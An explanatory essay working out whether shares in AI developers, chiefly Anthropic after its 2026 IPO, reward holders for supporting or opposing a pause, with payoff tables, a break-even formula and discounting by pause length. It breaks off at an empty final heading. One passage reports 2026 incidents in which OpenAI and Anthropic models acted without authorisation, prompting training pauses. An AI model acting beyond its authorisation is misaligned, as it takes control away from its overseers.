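# Limited liability, extinction risk and what shares in an AI company reward

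## What a share pays, and why extinction risk makes it a disputed incentive

Equity is ownership of part of a company, held as shares or as options to buy shares. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, pays its staff heavily in equity, and some holders have said in public that AI might kill everyone. A share would be worthless if that happened, so some people think that owning shares gives the holder a reason to prevent it. Others answer that shares pay off only in futures where people survive, and that a slowdown that makes the company less valuable in those futures costs the holder money. The disagreement is about incentives, meaning which choice leaves the holder better off financially, not about what holders will or should do.

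### Shares, options and prices

A share entitles its holder to a fraction of whatever remains after a company has paid everyone else, including staff, suppliers, lenders and the tax authorities. The company may pay this money out as dividends or reinvest it, and a holder who wants cash sooner can sell the share.

Shares usually carry votes as well, but a holder's voting power need not match their financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes ordinary Class A shares that carry one vote each and a claim on profits. The seven cofounders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a trust can elect a majority of the board through its Class T stock. Neither class has a claim on profits. An ordinary employee can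 therefore have a large financial stake in a decision but very little influence over it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the exercise price. If the share price P is above the exercise price K, the holder can buy at K, sell at P and keep the difference. If it is below, the holder simply doesn't buy. The payoff is

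max(P − K, 0).

Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that Anthropic's employees held options with an average exercise price of $2.91. With the share at $83, exercising such an option yields $80.09. The option behaves much like a share, since a 10% fall in the share price takes about 10.4% off that gain. An option with an exercise price of $83, by contrast, would yield $37 if the share rose to $120 and nothing if it fell to $75, and a further fall to $20 would cost the holder nothing more.

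The price of a share depends on the profits buyers expect the company to make. Suppose a company will pay out everything it has in a year's time, and buyers think there is a 60% chance that this will be $150 a share and a 40% chance that it will be $20. The expected value is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 20 = $98. Buyers will usually pay less than that, because they have to wait and they dislike the risk. If news then makes the higher payout less likely, the price falls that day, before any profit has changed.

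This matters a lot for AI developers, whose present profits are small or negative. Based on figures from the company's filings in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. Buyers of the shares are paying for later years, so a change in their expectations for those years can move the price a long way.

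### Limited liability

Limited liability is the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's further debts or damages. Suppose a small manufacturer fails with $3 million in machines and cash and $5 million in debts, owed partly to a bank and partly to customers whom its product injured. If all the creditors rank equally, each recovers 60 cents on the dollar, and together they lose $2 million. A woman who paid $10,000 for 1% of the shares loses her $10,000, but she does not owe 1% of the shortfall, which would be another $20,000.

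The rule doesn't protect people from liability for wrongs they commit themselves, and courts occasionally set it aside, for instance in cases of fraud. But ordinary shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If the manufacturer had owed $500 million, the woman would still have lost $10,000, and the bank and the injured customers would have borne the rest.

### How much Anthropic's staff hold

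Young technology companies pay in equity partly because they are short of cash and partly to give people a reason to stay. Besides options, the usual instrument is the restricted stock unit, a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions. The units usually vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reported that the units held by chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei pay out every quarter over several years, provided each is still at the company. Someone who resigns on such terms gives up any unvested units.

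Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering, or IPO. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story. By November 23 they had slipped to around $88, as reported by Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*

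Reports of the company's total value at the close conflict. The Straits Times gave about $1.75 trillion, Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion, and Cameron gave $1.27 trillion. All three give the same closing price, so they must be using different share counts, roughly 18 billion for the highest value and 13 billion for the lowest. The higher count might include shares that holders of options and similar rights have yet to receive, which could explain part of the gap, though employees' options and awards come to only about 2.9 billion shares. Anthropic's October prospectus doesn't resolve the conflict, because the price and the number of shares on offer were still blank. The highest value is at least consistent with the widely reported $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The conflict doesn't affect the value of an employee's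 stake, which depends on the share price and how many shares the employee has.

For the staff as a whole, Cameron used the numbers in Anthropic's filing, which lists around 1.8 billion options, over 1.1 billion other equity awards and about 5,300 employees. Multiplying these out gives the following estimates.

| Share price | Options, after paying $2.91 each | Other awards | Total | Average per employee |
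|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer) | $144bn | $91bn | $235bn | $44m |
| $88.00 (November 23) | $153bn | $97bn | $250bn | $47m |
| $97.17 (first close) | $170bn | $107bn | $277bn | $52m |

The top row is close to the $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per employee, reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Between the first close and November 23, a 9% fall in the share price reduced the average stake by about $5 million on paper.

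The $44 million average overstates what the typical employee holds. The investment firm Hill estimated that about 600 employees held at least $100 million each and that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. Close to half the staff would then hold less than $10 million, so the middle employee probably has about that much. If former employees own some of the options and awards, the average for current staff is also below $44 million.

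The cofounders' holdings are separate and much larger. According to Gerut, each holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth about $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price. A 1% move in the share price changes Dario Amodei's wealth by about $200 million, more than 100 times his annual salary of $1.4 million. All seven cofounders have pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding.

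Employees can't avoid the problem by selling all their shares at once. Fore reported that those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that they can sell another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. More than half of a typical holding stays tied to Anthropic's fortunes for longer. People at rival developers may soon be in a similar position, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*.

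### What a pause is and why it could cost shareholders money

A pause is a halt or marked slowdown in building or releasing more capable AI models, by one company or by many. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). By then, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers had backed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately, which would involve the whole industry. Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

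Lost sales are the most obvious cost. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic stopped releasing better models while its rivals carried on, these customers could move within weeks. If every developer stopped, customers would have nowhere better to go, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. Investors would still lose something, because the share price includes expected sales from future models, which would come later or not at all.

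A company that pauses alone may also lose its lead, and the loss could outlast the pause. Developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so a few months' advantage may compound. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. That position follows fairly naturally from the business plan, since an industry-wide pause would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, provided that everyone kept to it.

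Anthropic also rents most of its computing power under long contracts, and Kahn notes that it owes much of the money however little its customers use. Its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and stretching to 2045, totaled $900.9 billion in a November 10 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion, so if sales held steady, a year's revenue would not quite cover a year's commitments, even before wages and other expenses. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

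A pause of a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion that the company had on hand before the listing, enough to meet the coming year's commitments without any revenue from customers. Some spending would also stop. According to Rijo, the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long contracts. It could presumably give up some of that computing. It could also move machines from training new models to serving customers. The net cost to shareholders therefore depends heavily on how long a pause lasts and which developers join it, and a brief pause that bound every developer might cost them rather little.

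### How likely Amodei and Hubinger think catastrophe is

People inside the company don't describe the danger as remote. If it were, this would be an ordinary business calculation. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Nolan reported the post, which Hubinger wrote in support of a colleague who had just resigned.

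Amodei's number is higher but vaguer. Asked in a September 2025 interview for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his range as 10% to 25% and treats it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. His own words don't quite support that, because things could go really, really badly while people survive and Anthropic's shares still trade. For working out what a share pays, 25% is better read as an upper limit on his estimate of extinction, whereas Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is a lower limit on his own estimate and has a deadline.

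Both numbers are personal judgments that nobody can check. Hubinger's post came weeks before a record share sale, and some people took it for marketing. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. The typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts was lower, at 5% for extinction or something similarly severe.

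A shareholder deciding whether to back a pause also needs to know how much it would lower the risk, which neither Hubinger's estimate nor Amodei's includes. Suppose an Anthropic employee has $44 million in shares and agrees with Hubinger about the danger. A proposed pause would reduce the chance of extinction by some amount, but would also reduce the value of the shares by some percentage if humanity survives. Does the employee's stake provide a financial reason to support the pause or to resist it?

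## Work out the payoff in each outcome

Many people never weigh the pause's two effects against each other, because one of two short arguments seems to settle the employee's question first. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions.

### The "worthless shares" argument and the reply

People often argue that shareholders want to prevent extinction because it would make their shares worthless. This argument has no obvious author, and the nearest written versions concern everyone who builds AI, whether or not they own shares. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the puzzle of why anyone would work on a technology that kills its makers: "If everyone dies, they die too." Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) considers the similar view that if advanced AI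 systems put humanity at serious risk, "almost nobody would be motivated to deploy such systems". Grace rejects it, partly because what a person stands to lose by taking such a risk can be small compared with the benefits. The argument about shares goes further than either of these, since on that argument money alone is reason enough to prevent extinction, even for a shareholder who cares about nothing else.

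A share pays nothing after extinction, whatever its holder does, so someone interested only in money should ignore the risk of extinction and choose whatever makes the shares worth most if people survive.

Traders told a version of this long before anyone owned shares in an AI company. In *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017), Art Cashin recalls a day in the crisis when a rumor spread that Russia had launched its rockets. The Dow Jones index dropped near the close, and Cashin, then 18, tried to sell and failed. An older man who traded silver stocks told him that you should buy when the missiles are flying, because if you're wrong "the trade will never clear", meaning that everyone will be dead.

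Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, points out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, which would probably lose value if the companies stopped building and releasing models. The people whose job is to raise the alarm could therefore lose huge sums by doing so. *Making Sense of the Death Race* also considers survival. It describes an engineer who expects that everyone will probably die but doubts that their own work changes the odds much. Such an engineer collects money now and gets the biggest rewards if people survive and their own company wins. The supplement says this cynical explanation has some truth in it but is "somewhat overdoing things" as an account of why people build AI.

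### Four kinds of outcome

Listing what the shares pay in every case helps show which argument is right. Suppose a stake will be worth $10 million if people survive without a pause, and $7 million if they survive with one. People either would or wouldn't survive without the pause, and either would or wouldn't survive with it, which makes four combinations.

| Outcome | Stake without the pause | Stake with the pause | Effect of the pause on the holder |
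|---|---|---|---|
| People survive either way | $10m | $7m | loses $3m |
| Everyone dies either way | $0 | $0 | none |
| The pause saves everyone | $0 | $7m | gains $7m |
| The pause kills everyone | $10m | $0 | loses $10m |

The last row is possible because a pause could cause a catastrophe. For example, a less careful rival could take the lead while the company stood still, or the pause could delay a medicine that would have stopped an engineered plague. Nothing below depends on how likely this is, as long as the figure for survival with the pause accounts for it.

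The reply is right about the row in which everyone dies either way. The holder gets nothing in both cases, so the row gives no reason to prefer either choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called the general rule the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some circumstances, only the circumstances in which their results differ should affect the choice between them. Someone comparing two home insurance policies that differ only in their flood cover can ignore what the policies pay after a fire, however likely a fire is.

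Believing that extinction is mostly unavoidable does not, on its own, give a shareholder a new financial reason to slow AI down. The belief makes "everyone dies either way" far more likely and reduces the probabilities of the other three rows in proportion. The expected gains and losses from the pause shrink by the same proportion, so a pause that cost the holder money before still does.

Meredith Ervine, who writes about securities law, came across the same row from another direction in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (2026). A prospectus has to list the main risks to the investment, partly to protect the company against lawsuits, and Ervine wondered whether AI developers would list the end of humanity. "Investment" risk assumes that people can still invest, Ervine noted, and it was hard to see who would sue. (Ervine also thought it would be strange for a company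 to leave out the worst risk of all when its chief executive had discussed it in public, and Anthropic's prospectus did include it.)

### Where the reply goes wrong

In its strong form, the reply is that extinction can't affect the choice at all. The argument divides futures into those where people survive and those where they die, then drops the second group because shares pay nothing in it. The sure-thing principle doesn't allow this, because the pause can change which group the future falls into.

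The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a version of this mistake from the bombing of London in the Second World War. The argument is that if a bomb will kill you, precautions are useless, and if it won't, they are unnecessary, so there is no point in going to the shelter. The reasoning fails because going to the shelter affects whether the bomb kills you. The four-row table avoids this problem because each row already states what would happen under both choices, and choosing the pause can't move the world from one row to another.

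The silver trader in Cashin's story didn't make this mistake. Buying stocks in New York had no effect on Russian rockets, so only the first two rows could be true, and the trader's advice holds in both. An engineer who thinks their own work barely changes the odds is in nearly the same position. But a pause that lowers the risk of extinction gives the third row some probability. In that row the holder has $7 million instead of the worthless shares they would have had without the pause, and the strong form of the reply leaves that money out.

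An ordinary employee's support probably won't decide whether a pause happens, but that doesn't change whether the expected gain from supporting one exceeds the expected loss. If a staff petition raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, it brings one hundredth of both the gain and the loss expected from a pause, so whichever was larger is still larger. The comparison does change for someone who resigns in protest and gives up unvested shares, because they bear the whole loss personally while the benefit depends on what everyone else does. AI Impacts describes the general problem that if others will take the risk anyway, the real downside to taking it yourself is smaller.

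### The test

What remains is to weigh the third row against the losses in the first and fourth. Let s be the chance that people survive without the pause, and V the value of the stake if they do. Let s′ and V′ be the same two quantities with the pause. The shares pay nothing in an extinction outcome, so the stake has an expected value of sV without the pause and s′V′ with it. The pause makes the holder better off if

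s′V′ > sV.

Dividing both sides by s′V gives

V′/V > s/s′.

The left side is the fraction of its value that the stake keeps, given survival. The largest fraction it can lose without leaving the holder worse off, the break-even loss, is therefore

1 − s/s′ = (s′ − s)/s′.

Suppose the pause in the example raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%, which cuts the risk of extinction in half. Without the pause, the stake has an expected value of 0.90 × $10 million = $9.0 million. With the pause, it is 0.95 × $7 million = $6.65 million, so the holder loses $2.35 million in expected value.

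Adding up the rows of the table gives the same answer, an expected loss of $2.35 million. If the pause never causes a catastrophe, people survive with or without it in 90% of futures, and the holder loses $3 million in each, for an expected loss of $2.7 million. In another 5%, the pause saves everyone and the holder gains $7 million, for an expected gain of $0.35 million. In the remaining 5%, everyone dies either way, so the pause doesn't change the holder's payoff. If the pause instead saved everyone in 6% of futures and killed everyone in 1%, survival would still rise from 90% to 95% and the expected loss would still be $2.35 million.

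The break-even loss here is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, 90 pay $10 million each without the pause, for a total of $900 million. With the pause, 95 pay something, so each must pay at least about $9.47 million to match that total. The holder can therefore lose at most about $526,000 of the $10 million without being worse off.

A shareholder does gain from a pause if it lowers the value of the shares only slightly. If the pause took 3% off the shares instead of 30%, the stake would have an expected value of 0.95 × $9.7 million, or about $9.2 million, which is roughly $215,000 more than without the pause. The "worthless shares" argument is correct to that extent, but it wrongly assumes that the incentive must be strong because the disaster is so large.

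### The most that a pause can be worth to a shareholder

No pause can raise the chance of survival above 100%. The break-even loss grows as s′ grows, so it is largest when s′ = 1, where it equals

1 − s.

The largest fall in the shares that a holder should accept, even for a pause that is certain to save everyone, equals the original risk of extinction. A holder who thinks the risk is 10% should accept at most a 10% fall. In the example, a perfect pause would replace an expected $9.0 million with a guaranteed $7.0 million, leaving the holder $2 million worse off.

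Different beliefs about the risk give different limits.

| Extinction risk without a pause | Break-even loss if the pause halves the risk | Break-even loss if the pause removes the risk | Most the holder of a $10m stake can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | $100,000 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10% | $1.0m |
| 25% | 14.3% | 25% | $2.5m |

The middle row uses the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate, and the bottom row uses the upper limit of Amodei's. Even with a 25% risk, the 30% loss in the example is too large for the pause to break even. The original risk would have to be at least 30%, and at exactly 30%, the pause would have to eliminate it.

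Grace's AI Impacts page includes a case that fits the top row. Someone must choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call the project off, which would badly damage their career. They think there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. Grace argues that a person can care a great deal about humanity's future and still go ahead. If they cared only about the value of their shares, they would call the project off only if that lowered the share price by less than 1%, and many ordinary daily moves are larger than that.

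A wide range for the risk gives a wide range for the break-even loss. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to If Anyone Builds It. A pause that removed all the risk but cost a shareholder 30% would be a terrible deal at 5% and a good one at 50%. If the pause only halved a 50% risk, the break-even loss would be 33%, so the 30% pause would barely be worth it.

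The same reduction in risk is worth more to a shareholder when survival is unlikely. Raising survival from 90% to 95% justifies giving up 5.3% of the payoff, while raising it from 10% to 15% justifies giving up 33%. In the second case, the shareholder gives up part of a payoff they were unlikely to receive and becomes 50% more likely to receive the rest. Shareholders who are fairly optimistic about AI, as most presumably are, therefore have the least to gain from reducing the risk.

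Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%. If the pause halves that risk, the Anthropic employee with $44 million in shares can afford to lose about $2.3 million of their value. If the pause removes the risk completely, the employee can afford to lose $4.4 million. A larger loss would give the employee a financial reason to oppose the pause.

Anthropic seems aware that its staff could face a loss far outside this range. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one candidate wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had told the interviewer they "would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. The answer accurately described the candidate's financial interest. No pause can justify a 100% loss to someone who looks only at the shares, unless extinction is otherwise certain, in which case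 they have nothing to lose. An employer that wants staff to accept such a loss has to look for people with other motives.

### Prices, early sales and options

The test uses V, the value of the stake given survival, and the market price is a better guide to V than to sV. Buyers who kept their cash would be protected from a crash in AI stocks but not from extinction, because dollars would be as worthless as shares if everyone died. They therefore have little reason to pay less for the shares because of extinction risk. The employee's $44 million goes into the formula as V, and its expected value with a 10% risk of extinction is $39.6 million.

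This is only roughly right, since people who expect to die within a few years may prefer to spend their money now, which would push down the price of every long-term investment. Timing matters more directly for holders who plan to sell. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so an employee who sells next year may have years to enjoy the money even if everyone later dies. Shares sold before a catastrophe pay out in every row of the table. If a pause lowers the price before the sale, the holder loses money on those shares, with no financial gain from a better chance of survival to offset the loss.

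Anthropic's employees can sell 45% of their stock by the time the company has announced its 2026 earnings. Suppose an employee with $10 million in stock does so and holds the rest until after the danger has passed. The $4.5 million from the sale is safe from extinction, and the other $5.5 million pays only if people survive. If a pause again raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95% and costs nothing, it increases the expected total from $9.45 million to $9.725 million. The break-even loss falls from 5.3% to about 2.8%. It is zero for someone who sells everything before a catastrophe could happen, so the strong form of the reply is correct in that case.

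Options can further reduce the fall in the share price that a holder would tolerate. The break-even loss applies to the holder's stake, and an option loses value faster than the share does in percentage terms. The difference is tiny for the average employee option, which has an exercise price of $2.91. But with the share at $83, an option with an exercise price of $60 would yield only $23, and a fall of about 1.5% in the share price would remove 5.3% of that. Staff who joined recently and received options at a high exercise price would therefore have more reason, dollar for dollar, to oppose a costly pause than those who joined early. This calculation ignores the extra value an option has before it expires because the share price might rise, which softens the effect somewhat.

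Risk aversion works in the other direction. The test compares expected dollars, but most people would rather have $9 million for certain than a 90% chance of $10 million and a 10% chance of nothing. Suppose the value of money to the holder is its square root, so four times as much money is only twice as good. Suppose also that the holder has no other savings and regards extinction as being as bad as ending up with nothing. The break-even loss in the example then rises from 5.3% to 10.2%. A perfect pause justifies a loss of up to 19%, so the 30% pause still fails. The limit of 1 − s therefore holds for expected dollars but not for every way of valuing money.

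### No worse than bankruptcy

The calculation for the pause is identical to one for an ordinary business decision. A company might have a 10% chance of going bankrupt and leaving its shareholders with nothing, perhaps because it can't pay for computing power it has agreed to rent. Raising money on worse terms would cut that chance to 5% but leave existing holders with a smaller share of the company. For someone with a $10 million stake, the chance that the shares pay something would rise from 90% to 95%, so the holder should accept a loss of up to 5.3% in exchange.

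The formula counts both bankruptcy and extinction as zero, so it leaves out every other difference between them. After a bankruptcy, the holder still has a life, a family and any savings held elsewhere, customers switch to another supplier, and most of the staff find other jobs, whereas extinction leaves nobody alive. Shareholders do take bankruptcy seriously, but a holder who looked only at the shares would take extinction only as seriously as bankruptcy.

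The gap is easier to see for the company as a whole. Reports put Anthropic's total value at the first day's close between about $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion. One extra percentage point in the probability of survival is worth 1% of that to its shareholders together, or $13 billion to $17.5 billion. With about 8.3 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths. If Anthropic's owners considered only the value of their shares, they should be willing to pay about $160 to $210 to prevent each expected death.

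## Estimate what a pause would change

To use the break-even test, a shareholder has to estimate how much a pause would improve the odds of survival, and how much it would lower the value of the shares if people survive. Both estimates compare the pause with what would happen without it, and they depend mostly on what the company's rivals do, then on how long the pause lasts. If Anthropic declines to build a dangerous model and OpenAI builds a similar one three months later, Anthropic's pause has delayed such a model by three months and achieved very little else.

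### A company that pauses alone

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and one developer's pause removes a tenth of that risk while the others continue. The chance of survival rises from 90% to 91%, so the break-even loss is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. For the employee with $44 million in Anthropic shares, that is about $480,000. The one-tenth reduction is a guess, but when several developers are close in capability, most of the danger probably remains if only one stops.

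A pause by one company alone could easily cost it more than 1.1%, because leads are short. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong forum post). A company that stopped for three months could fall from first place to third.

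Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how much value a company loses when it slips slightly. According to Mowshowitz, its models did poorly for a while compared with its competitors', and revenue grew by only 45% in three months. Prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4% on the news, and Mowshowitz thinks the drop would have been larger if traders hadn't already known about the models' poor showing. Even 4% is nearly four times the break-even loss.

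Some people think a lone pause would make survival less likely. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, describes a developer that sees about an 80% chance of things going right if it moves quickly, and about 60% if someone else in the race does. If "going right" means survival and pausing hands the lead to someone else, the break-even loss is (0.60 − 0.80)/0.60, or −33%, so the shares would have to gain a third in value to make up for the extra danger. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if his own company reaches superintelligence first. The more an employee trusts their own employer over its rivals, the worse a lone pause looks to them, and people presumably choose their employer partly on that basis.

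The estimate should also include the chance that others follow. If a leading developer stopped and said publicly that it was afraid of killing everyone, governments and rivals might take the danger more seriously. Suppose this has a 10% chance of leading to an industry-wide pause, which would raise the chance of survival to 95%. The overall chance of survival is then 0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 95% = 91.4%, and the break-even loss rises from 1.1% to 1.5%. If the chance that others follow is 50%, the break-even loss is 3.2%. Amodei believes in a milder version of this effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that rivals become much more interested in a safety practice once a few job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

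Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the only step it commits to whatever its rivals do is letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic had already said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

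This position suits Anthropic's shareholders, but someone who accepted RogerDearnaley's numbers and cared only about survival would take it too, so it is weak evidence about the company's motives.

### A pause that binds rivals

A pause would probably reduce the risk more and lower the share price less if every leading developer joined. Suppose a joint pause halves the 10% risk, and the shares lose only 2% of their value because no company gives up a lead. That loss is well below the break-even loss of 5.3%, so the expected value of the $44 million stake rises from $39.6 million to about $41.0 million.

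A pause might raise profits, since developers spend heavily on new models partly because their rivals do. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion a year before training costs, and each spends $30 billion on training.

| | Profit of company A | Profit of company B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep training | $20bn | $20bn |
| Only A pauses and loses most of its customers | $15bn | $55bn |
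| Both pause | $50bn | $50bn |

Each company would gain from a joint pause, but would gain more by continuing while the other paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July. The example overstates the gain from a joint pause because it leaves out the delay to profits from future models.

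Commentators have suggested other ways a joint slowdown could be profitable. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, argues that a slowdown would give overstretched developers time to recoup their spending. It could also delay stricter laws, and costly safety standards and chip export limits could keep smaller competitors from catching up. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

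If a pause makes the shares more valuable, shareholders have a financial reason to favor it whether or not it makes anyone safer. Suppose an industry agreement added 10% to the value of the shares but raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 18%, perhaps because careless developers outside the agreement took the lead. The expected value of the shares would still rise slightly, since 0.82 × 1.10 is a little more than 0.90.

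The benefit of a joint pause to a shareholder also depends on rivals complying. Suppose the shares lose 2% if everyone complies, but if rivals cheat, the shares lose 15% and survival rises only to 91%. The shareholder then benefits from the pause only if the chance of full compliance is above about 80%. That gives shareholders a financial reason to insist on verification, as Anthropic does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with its rivals, though agreement might be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Even if the American companies complied perfectly, Chinese developers could catch up within 6 to 12 months on Amodei's estimate, and a longer pause would start to resemble one company pausing alone.

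Antitrust law is another obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

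Amodei anticipated this problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay falls well short of that. But a successful antitrust plaintiff in the US can recover three times its damages, so a shareholder should value any private deal somewhat lower to account for lawsuits. A pause required by law would largely avoid this cost.

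### Weeks, years and open-ended halts

A pause postpones income, and investors pay less for income that comes later. The discount rate is the annual rate at which they mark it down. At 10%, a dollar due in a year is worth 1/1.10 today, or about 91 cents. Suppose a pause delays all of a company's future profits by the length of the pause and has no other effect on them. A pause of T years then multiplies the value of the shares by

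1/1.10^T.

The last column of the table shows how far the pause would have to reduce a 10% risk of extinction for the holder to break even.

| Length of pause | Fall in share value | Risk must fall from 10% to |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Six weeks | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| Six months | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| One year | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Two years | 17.4% | impossible |
| Five years | 37.9% | impossible |

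A six-week delay therefore has to remove about a tenth of the risk, and a one-year pause has to remove nine tenths of it. A pause longer than about 13 months can't benefit this holder financially, even if it makes survival certain. A holder who puts the original risk at 25% could accept a pause of up to three years. Investors in a company as risky as an AI developer may well want a return of more than 10% a year. If they want 20%, the limits fall to about 7 months for the first holder and 19 months for the second.

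The table probably overstates the cost of a joint pause, because developers could go on selling the models they already have. If half the shares' value came from existing models, a one-year pause would cost about 4.5% instead of 9.1%. The table probably understates the cost of a lone pause, because it counts profits that may be gone by the time the company starts again.

An open-ended halt is harder to value because nobody knows when it will end. Suppose governments stop all training of more capable models, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that they allow it again. The halt would then last five years on average, and at a 10% discount rate the delayed profits would lose a third of their value. If investors came to think the halt was permanent, they would count only the profits from existing models.

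Long pauses may matter most for survival. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. If safety requires a slowdown that long, a shareholder who thinks the risk is 10% has a financial reason to support a delay of a few weeks but oppose a pause long enough to work. A five-year pause could break even only for someone who thought the risk was at least 38%.

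### The delays of 2026

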